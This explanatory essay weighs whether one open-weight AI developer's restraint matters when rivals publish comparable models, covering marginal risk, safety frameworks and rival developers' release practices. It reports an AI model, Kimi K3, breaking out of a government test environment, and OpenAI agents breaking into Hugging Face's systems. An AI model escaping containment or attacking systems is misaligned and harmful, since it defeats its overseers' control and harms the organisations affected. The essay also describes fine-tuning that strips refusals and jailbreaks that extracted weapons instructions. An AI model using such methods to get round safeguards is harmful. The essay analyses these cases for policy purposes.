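# Whether one open-weight developer's restraint matters when rivals release comparable models

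## What is the argument that one developer's restraint is pointless?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Several large developers publish models this way, including Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Others, such as Anthropic, keep their models on servers they control and give customers only remote access. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and a small team can adapt one to a language that large developers neglect. But a criminal can download the same file, so developers have to decide whether some models are too dangerous to publish.

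A common view is that a single firm's decision to withhold a model doesn't matter. Suppose Meta builds a model that could help people attack power grids or grow pathogens, and withholds it. If DeepSeek or Alibaba then publishes a comparable model, anyone who wanted Meta's can use that one instead, and Meta has given up users for nothing. People make the same argument about government bans. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who thinks an American ban on open weights would stop only legitimate American users while bad actors abroad kept downloading them. MacCarthy compares this to the old slogan about outlawing guns and finds neither argument convincing.

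The view combines several claims that can be true or false separately. It sounds like common sense, and parts of it may be right.

### What publishing the weights gives away

Weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, billions of them in a large model, until the model answers usefully. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research that more than 100 experts helped to shape. Someone who downloads finished weights gets the product of that kind of spending and needs only the hardware to run it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*: some companies control your dealings with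 the helper, and others let you take it home and do whatever you want with it. (Open-weight is a looser label than open source. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code.)

Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it. OpenAI did so in April 2025, restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update had made the model flatter users and encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025. When the paper was written, users were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not recall the copies. The company knew this before the release. When its chief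 executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch that July, he wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer*, 2025).

Copies can become harder to find, however. If Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, takes one down, many casual users will give up. Bengio and colleagues consider such removals a significant barrier to less determined users. A motivated user will still find a copy that somebody kept. MacCarthy gives this obstacle more weight than most writers do, because a ban could also apply to the cloud companies whose servers people may need to run a large model.

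Users can also remove a model's safeguards. A company that sells access to a model usually surrounds it with filters, separate programs that screen requests and answers, but these don't protect a copy running elsewhere unless its new owner installs them. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and this safeguard is in the weights themselves. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to undo this training in OpenAI's gpt-oss by training it further and rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

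Most people who want a model without refusals don't even need to remove them themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, point to thousands of "uncensored" variants already posted on Hugging Face. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models (that is, train them further on new examples), which can also wear away refusals, but the company can watch for this and cut the customer off. The developer of an open-weight model can't, so the model should be judged by what it can do once every refusal is gone.

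### Safety frameworks and release thresholds

Since 2023 many developers have published safety frameworks, policies that set out which capabilities or risks will lead them to add safeguards, delay a release or decide against it. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or revised one in 2025. Developers typically build these frameworks from conditional promises, such as a promise to take certain steps before going further if tests find that a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risk.

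A release threshold is the level of capability or risk above which a developer says it will not publish weights, or will publish them only on conditions. Meta's framework has a tier at which the company does not release the model at all. DeepSeek had published nothing comparable until 3 December 2026, when it announced the conditions under which it might withhold weights. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the company will judge downloads separately from access through its website, so customers may be able to use a model they cannot download.

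These commitments are mostly voluntary, and outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies keep them. A developer can set a threshold by what its model can do or by how the model compares with those that others have already released. The second kind, a relative threshold, turns the argument that "rivals have done it anyway" into company policy.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument that one developer's restraint is pointless needs the following:

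1. Rivals will release comparable weights.
2. Those weights will be comparable in danger, and not only in general ability.
3. Rivals' choices do not depend on what this developer does.
4. The timing of a release makes no difference.
5. If holding back changes no outcome, the developer has no reason to hold back.

If all of these premises hold, the conclusion follows. Whatever the developer decides, rivals supply a substitute, meaning another model that would serve the same user for the same purpose, and nothing of value happens in the meantime. The same harm therefore occurs whether or not the developer holds back, so the counterfactual impact of its restraint, the difference between the two outcomes, is zero. The premises up to this point are matters of fact or forecast. The last is the moral premise that a developer has no reason to hold back if doing so makes no difference.

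The claim that rivals will publish has the most visible support. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI, with developers increasingly starting from Alibaba's Qwen models or from DeepSeek. That alone does little to show that one developer's restraint is pointless. If Alibaba publishes a model that matches Meta's on general exams but knows much less virology, it is no substitute for someone who wanted Meta's model for help with a virus. Exame describes the reverse case in its account of DeepSeek's policy, where a system can trail the leaders in broad rankings and still show a worrying ability at one task. DeepSeek compares models field by field for that reason.

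Suppose the rival's model is good because its makers trained it on the outputs of Meta's model, a technique called distillation. Then Meta's choice partly determines what the rival has to publish, so it is wrong to assume that the rival's release is independent of Meta's. If the rival would have published anyway, but nine months later, Meta's restraint is pointless only if nobody could have used those nine months to repair vulnerable software or prepare in some other way.

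The argument's moral premise can be false even if all its forecasts are correct. Many people think it is wrong to sell a weapon to a known murderer even if the shop next door would sell him one.

A milder version of the argument, probably the one most of its defenders would settle for, is that restraint achieves little rather than nothing. Its factual premises need only be roughly true, so one counterexample does not refute it. But it no longer follows directly that restraint is pointless. A small reduction in the chance of a very large harm may be worth a good deal, so defenders must also identify the downsides of restraint and show that they outweigh this benefit.

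The following sections test the premises, starting with who the rivals are.

### Degrees of restraint

So far restraint has meant keeping the weights private, but a developer has other options. It can delay the release, publish a model that lacks the dangerous ability, or give a limited group access first and watch for unexpected uses before publishing to everyone, which Casper and colleagues discuss as staged deployment. Inc. Russia reports that under DeepSeek's new policy, the company may postpone a release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities when it cannot show a sufficient margin of safety for one of its most capable models. By then, Alibaba and Tencent had released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

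Removing an ability is in principle the most attractive option, because the public still gets nearly all of the model, but the ability may not stay removed. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering harmful material out of the training data resisted later tampering ten times better than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues find that filtering out a whole scientific field seems to work, but narrower filters often don't. They add that nobody yet knows how well filtering works for skills like hacking, where attack and defence draw on the same knowledge.

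The futility argument is stronger against some of these options than others. If a developer delays release by six months, the argument depends almost entirely on how soon rivals will release comparable models. If it removes a model's hacking skills before release, the argument depends on whether rivals leave those skills in their own models, which a high score on a general benchmark doesn't show.

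### Marginal risk and total risk

Much of the debate about these premises uses the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose. The usual reference is Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who ask in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* what additional risk society bears because of open models "relative to pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points". Some of them had already suggested this in a policy brief, which is summarised in the Columbia University proceedings *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

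Kapoor and colleagues were responding to studies that showed a language model could supply accurate information about dangerous pathogens but did not consider that the same information was on the internet. They propose that an analyst take six steps: name the threat and the likely attacker, establish how large the risk is without open models, identify existing defences, show evidence that open models add to the risk, estimate how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions made. They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own trial runs in early 2024, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searching for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made such pictures much easier for non-experts to produce.

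The definition in the 2026 safety report is nearly the same: the extent to which a release "counterfactually increases societal risk" beyond that from existing models or other technologies. But Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases over successive releases can compound into a large increase in total risk.

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the amount it adds to the total risk from the models and tools already available. Suppose that each of ten successive releases raises total risk by 5 percent. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but total risk ends up 63 percent higher than it started. Similarly, if two models are equally dangerous, releasing the second adds almost no risk once the first is out, but releasing both may still be much worse than releasing neither. Marginal risk can therefore be low while total risk is high and rising, and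 a low marginal risk does not show that the models already available are safe.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. A developer can look up which models exist today, but the futility argument depends on a forecast of which models rivals will publish. Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical baselines, but under their sixth step the analyst must state the forecast as an assumption. They also say their method is not a complete guide to release decisions, since it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot capture dangers nobody has thought of yet.

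### The reasoning in use: gpt-oss

OpenAI went through a version of this reasoning before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since 2019. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company went beyond its standard tests to ask whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On the second question, Wallace and colleagues, who did the testing at OpenAI, explain that because a developer can do so little once weights are out, they emphasized "differential harm", the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology, more than in earlier releases. They compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (another Chinese developer) and Alibaba, and found that on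 most of the biology tests at least one of these already came close to its performance. They concluded that there was "minimal marginal risk", and OpenAI released the models.

OpenAI had also concluded that gpt-oss stayed below its "High" threshold even after deliberate attempts to make it more dangerous. That absolute limit already permitted release, and the comparison with rivals was further support, so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI published something dangerous because others had. OpenAI did not face the harder case of a model that exceeded the absolute limit but was level with its rivals.

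The comparison still drew criticism. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured itself against "a moving target", because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. A guest commentator in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects from the other side that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, and warns against keeping the most capable systems behind paywalls because of speculative risks.

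In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Ryan Greenblatt made a rough guess that the release would cause perhaps 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, though he still thought it would save lives on balance over the longer term. He added that the expected number of deaths would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer publishing weights, or if the others were always at least as careful, so the harm from releasing the same model depends on what other companies do.

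## Which developers lead in open-weight models, and how did the lead move from Meta to China?

In 2023 Meta was the main supplier of open-weight models, and few rivals were able to release comparable ones. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Llama models, launched that February, gave Meta influence over what outside developers built, even while competitors earned more by selling access to closed models. Many Chinese laboratories also began by building on Llama, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief on China's open models. If Meta had stopped publishing then, many people would have had to change their plans.

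By early December 2026 the highest-scoring open-weight model came from Moonshot AI, and the highest-scoring American one came from Amazon.

### From Llama to Qwen and DeepSeek

Alibaba was already developing its Qwen models when DeepSeek, a much smaller company in Hangzhou, got the world's attention with R1, published on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. It was roughly level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science benchmarks, and far cheaper. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives DeepSeek's price as $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), when OpenAI was charging $60 for o1-preview.

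Chinese companies also loosened their licences. In 2024, Alibaba limited some sizes of Qwen 2.5 to research, and DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, both released in 2025, came with licences that let people use, alter and redistribute them almost freely. Meinhardt and colleagues think the success of such models pressured other developers to open theirs. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025.

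Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 but did not regain the lead. By 4 December that year, no Llama model was among the top 25 open models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between competing answers. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 Chinese releases above the best American entry, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The only other non-Chinese model in the top 25 was Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral.

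The count of 22 releases overstates the competition, because Alibaba and DeepSeek accounted for 15 of them, often with several versions of the same model. The rest came from Z.ai, Moonshot and the delivery company Meituan. The margins were also modest. The top model led gpt-oss-120b by 74 points, which means voters would prefer its answer about six times in ten under the Elo formula that such rankings use. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can tune a model to please the voters.

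### The leaders of 2026

During 2026 the lead passed from one Chinese company, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), to another, Moonshot. Just before July, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the leading open model. Taboga puts it about five points below the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and came third on the index, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Taboga adds that Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also regularly publish high-quality open models.

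On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 5 of the index, which gives 60 percent of its weight to tests whose questions or answers are private. The revision widened the measured gap between the best open and closed models from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, scored 58, and Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. The next open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, scored 32 each, below Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36 (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*).

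The wider gap could mean that open models had been scoring well partly because public test questions were in their training data. They could also be weaker at long practical tasks, which count for more in the new version. Artificial Analysis changed both the test questions and the weight given to long tasks at once, so the total score doesn't show how much each change contributed. Either way, a three-point gap on the old index was weak evidence that open models had nearly caught up.

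Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and published the weights on 4 November. It ranked first among open models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which scores models using records of real user sessions, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

### American companies return to open weights

By then, according to Nolan, Meta's commitment to open weights had become less clear because the company had started to mix open and proprietary releases. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it would also release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. In an accompanying essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the United States should try to have the best open models in the world instead of restricting foreign ones.

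Meta then released the larger model on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says the model met its framework's thresholds for release. The licence has some commercial restrictions but lets many developers use the model for free.

Meta's claim to the American lead lasted less than seven weeks. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a low-cost model for long, multi-step tasks. Hindustan Times' *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (2026) describes it as a rival to both Chinese models and closed American ones. Two days later Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the leading models on the Progress Index, a separate scale that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 points and Ergo 323, while the best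 closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. By his measure, the leading American open model was about three months behind the Chinese one.

Other American developers also publish weights. Nvidia has its Nemotron models, Google has the smaller Gemma family, and Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model in July 2026. In China, Baidu published the weights of another low-cost model in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

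### Downloads, derivatives and tokens

People who say that China has won in open weights usually cite one of three measures of adoption. They count different things.

Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face in September 2025. Over the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of all downloads there, narrowly ahead of American developers at 15.8 percent. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while an automated script may download the same files every night.

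Derivatives are altered versions of a model that people upload after training it further, so counting them shows which models developers choose to build on. China's lead was much larger by this measure. In September 2025, 63 percent of new derivatives on Hugging Face had a Chinese base model. But hobbyists upload far more variants than anyone uses, and companies that adapt a model for their own products usually don't upload the result.

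The third measure, and the only one with good figures for 2026, is the number of tokens that pass through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of competing models. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 64 percent of this traffic in January 2025, 62 percent a year later and 23 percent by July 2026. Their own traffic grew almost fortyfold over those eighteen months, but the rest of the market grew faster. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that the five busiest models on the site that July were all Chinese and open-weight, one each from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. In the latest week tracked by 3 December, Chinese laboratories had 73 percent of tokens and American ones 19 percent.

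OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch easily, and its data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its figures by country also mix open and closed models, so 73 percent is not the share of Chinese open-weight models. Most consumers who use an AI system, however, still use an American one, usually closed. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that American models had 81 percent of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026.

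For the futility argument, these numbers mostly show what a developer gives up by holding back. If Meta withholds a model, people who build on its models can switch to popular alternatives and may not come back. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs one that is available and capable enough, whether or not it is popular.

### National models on Chinese weights

Some governments have funded models built on Chinese weights. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with partial funding from the state's Geniac programme. The model's configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Abeja, another Japanese company with Geniac funding, built its model on Qwen, and Singapore built its flagship model, Sea-Lion, on Qwen too. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes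 this as common among countries that have no leading laboratories and so have to build on somebody else's model.

DeepSeek first published V3 in December 2024, well over a year before Rakuten released the model it built on V3. Weights already in circulation can be good enough for this kind of customer, and a new model from Meta might not have changed Rakuten's choice.

### How many developers could fill a gap?

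At the end of 2026, at least five developers had recently published weights at or near the open frontier: Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China, and Amazon and Meta in the United States. The count is rough because Meta's inclusion rests largely on its own claim. Behind them are Xiaomi, Tencent, MiniMax, Baidu, Mistral, OpenAI, Nvidia and Alibaba, which now keeps some of its strongest models closed. A year earlier, Meinhardt and colleagues had counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open models. Premise 1 therefore looks much more plausible than it would have in 2023, when a gap left by Meta would have been hard to fill.

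The five leading developers are not all independent of one another, however, because three of them answer to the Chinese government. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the success of open models to Beijing's support and see no guarantee that it will continue. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* adds, from the same research, that a serious accident or a perceived threat to national security could lead the government to restrict open releases quickly. If it did, three of the main suppliers the futility argument relies on could stop publishing in the same month. Companies also change their release policies without a government order, as Baidu did when it moved from closed to open models and as Meta has done in both directions.

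How much one company's restraint matters depends on the company and on how the models are compared. If Moonshot had not published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the best open-weight model would have scored 32 instead of 46 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, at least until Amazon published Ergo four weeks later. On the general Arena leaderboard, it would have made almost no difference. In mid-November Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1485 points there, GLM-5.3 had 1482 and the older Kimi K3 had 1487, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), all within the margin of error. Arena voters judge answers to their own everyday questions, many of which are too easy to separate the models. Someone planning a serious cyberattack probably has harder tasks in mind, so the index is the more relevant comparison, although neither measures danger directly.

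Meta no longer led in October. Twelve days after it released Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis published a new index that named models from DeepSeek and Z.ai as the leaders among weights already released. The top open score would probably have been the same if Meta had kept its model private.

Scores don't measure the hardware a model needs, and there Meta's absence might have mattered more. Kimi K3.1 Pro's files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is too much for ordinary home computers. Meta says that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktops with a combined terabyte of memory, and that it is the first model in its class to do so. If that is right, Moonshot had no equivalent for someone who wanted to run a strong model at home, where no cloud company could see what they asked it.

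## What safety tests and release limits do the rival developers apply?

When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it could say that the model met the thresholds in a published framework. Its rivals had almost no comparable written policies for most of 2026, and people who call restraint futile often assume that a less careful company would therefore soon supply whatever Meta withheld. But a company can test a model without telling anyone, and it can weaken or withhold one without a written policy. In October and November, three Chinese developers weakened or withheld a leading model.

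### Written policies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the safety practices of nine AI companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology. For its summer edition it collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies, and seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas. The institute found no published safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. Six companies that publish open weights received these grades:

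| Developer | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities and checks by outsiders. Meta trails OpenAI in this category but is ahead of the other four companies in the table. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, privacy and past incidents. The panel credited the Chinese companies' ratings mostly to Chinese regulation.

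The grades also depend on what a company discloses. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and a company that tested its models carefully but published nothing would probably get an F for risk assessment. The index does not cover Moonshot or Tencent. DeepSeek's grade predates the conditions for withholding weights that it announced on 3 December, although Exame notes that the company has not yet named any model it will withhold under them.

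A written framework doesn't guarantee restraint either. The same index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to a dangerous limit.

### Published test results

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, published a review of safety disclosures for 857 models that the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, only 31 had a published safety result that readers could match to the specific model. For nine of those, the result was available at or before launch.

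SemiAnalysis counted specific findings about a named model, such as how often it produced harmful output, how well it resisted jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) or whether it had dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company had trained or evaluated a model for safety. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the releases.

According to Arab48's account of the report, the researchers read model cards, release notes and technical reports for 741 product models and 116 research models, and did not apply one version's results to another. If Alibaba published a thorough test of only the largest of ten sizes of a model, the count would record one disclosure for ten releases. Companies also split and name their versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank them by safety.

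The headline figure of 3.6 percent is therefore a poor guide to the few models that could do serious harm, because it also counts small models and releases from years ago. The report also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of its dangerous capabilities in all three of cyberattack, biology and loss of control. That finding is more relevant to the futility argument.

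OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major launches, but SemiAnalysis did not calculate what share of all American releases has one. That share might also be low if it were calculated in the same way, with every small version included.

SemiAnalysis stressed that it could search only for published results and that companies may have run tests privately. Outsiders also cannot match some test results to a model. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, released evaluations of 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Z.ai's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute's tests have identified serious risks in Chinese models, but that most of the published results are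 anonymous. Someone deciding whether to download a particular Qwen model therefore learns almost nothing from them.

DeepSeek says in a general document about its models that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a statistic in DeepSeek's technical papers showing that jailbreaks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. The company claimed that a "risk control system" had solved the problem. Testers at the China Media Project, a research group, then used a simple, years-old trick on DeepSeek's own website to obtain instructions for making explosives and anthrax.

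### Refusals and filters

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2, one of the leading Chinese models, tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology that could serve either medicine or weapons). GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

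Refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight model, as the tests on gpt-oss showed. Even if GLM-5.2 had refused everything, that would not have held a determined attacker back for long. Still, training a model to refuse obvious requests for help with attacks is one of the easier precautions a developer can take, and Z.ai seems either to have skipped it or to have failed to make it work. This finding is one of the easiest to check, since anyone with suitable hardware can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the test.

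Refusals can also hinder defenders, because security teams need a model that will discuss attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't adapt within a week as ransomware gangs can.

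Closed models also fail these tests. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work across many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix the models on their own servers.

Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size. A school or bank that runs an open-weight chatbot could add Shieldstral as a filter, and outsiders can test the filter. But it doesn't limit Mistral's own releases, and someone who downloads a model to plan a crime won't install the filter.

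### Changes before release in 2026

Z.ai did more before it published the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. It carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg. The warnings did not reduce the model's capabilities, but they gave the owners of vulnerable systems some time to repair them. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well this worked, because it is the warned organisations that know whether the warnings came early enough, and those that Z.ai missed may not know they were at risk.

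Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Before the planned release of its weights, the British and American government institutes that test AI models assessed its hacking ability, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment belonging to the British institute. It did not go on to attack other organisations, but researchers said the episode showed that the model lacked cybersecurity controls. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July anyway.

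Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October, less able to attack computer systems. It said it had removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that nobody outside the company had verified the results.

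If those scores are the share of tasks completed, the reduced model failed twice as often as the other version. But K3.1 Pro still did better than K3, so the weights Moonshot published in November were better at hacking than those it published in July. Moonshot's stated aim is only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which still allows each new model to be better at hacking than the last.

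Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that comes after a model has learned from a huge body of text. The filtering therefore probably left in place whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, unless Moonshot had filtered that earlier text too. K3 is also public, so someone with enough computing power could add to it the hacking practice that Moonshot left out, though few criminal groups could afford training on Moonshot's scale.

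Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the reduction unusually frank for a product launch and notes that outsiders could not check any of its figures before the weights came out. Since 4 November they have been able to measure the released model's hacking ability, but they cannot check the size of the reduction without the unfiltered version, which Moonshot did not release. Moonshot still published a number for a dangerous capability of a named model eleven days before anyone could download it. That should count as a disclosure under SemiAnalysis's definition, and very few of the 857 earlier releases had one at launch.

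Tencent released Hy4 on the day Moonshot published its weights. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company restricted the model's security training to defensive material. It filtered out content on writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), taking programs apart to see how they work, and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). Defenders also use these skills, so Hy4 may be less useful to them too.

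Outsiders can test Hy4 because its weights are public, but it is harder to tell whether a poor score comes from the filtering or from the model being weak at such tasks in general. They could compare it with an early version whose weights Tencent had already published. On the page that accompanies those files, *Hy4 Preview*, Tencent says it would "rather ship early and hear what breaks". It was referring to faults such as spending too long on complex tasks, for which the approach makes sense. But if users reported a dangerous ability, Tencent could not take the files back.

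### Alibaba's closed flagship

On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* says that smaller open-weight versions will follow. Withholding the weights is the easiest measure in this period to verify, because it only requires checking whether the files are available, and the most effective against someone who wants to run the full model privately.

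Alibaba also described changes to the model itself. It kept knowledge that helps people find and fix software flaws but left out material meant to improve attacks, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. It also added training data and further post-training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Overnight*. Outsiders can question Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's service, but when it declines to answer, they can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge, was trained to refuse, or sits behind a filter. They will learn more from the smaller versions once they can download them.

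Safety may not have been Alibaba's main reason for keeping the Qwen4-Max weights private. The company said its internal evaluations had found no evidence that the model would significantly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks. If it believed that, it had little safety reason to withhold the weights, but it had an obvious commercial one. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives the price as $1.50 per million input tokens, and competing cloud companies can't offer the model for less without the weights. Smaller open versions would still keep developers building on Qwen.

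Alibaba's motive makes no difference to someone who wants to misuse Qwen4-Max, but it affects what the company might release next. A company that closes its models to protect sales might keep a harmless one private for years and publish a dangerous one when a rival's free model starts taking its customers.

### Cyber and biology

Ding and Anderson connect the Chinese restrictions to pressure from Beijing, which in October had proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. This pressure may explain why the most specific measures concern hacking. It also means companies could loosen the restrictions if the government lost interest.

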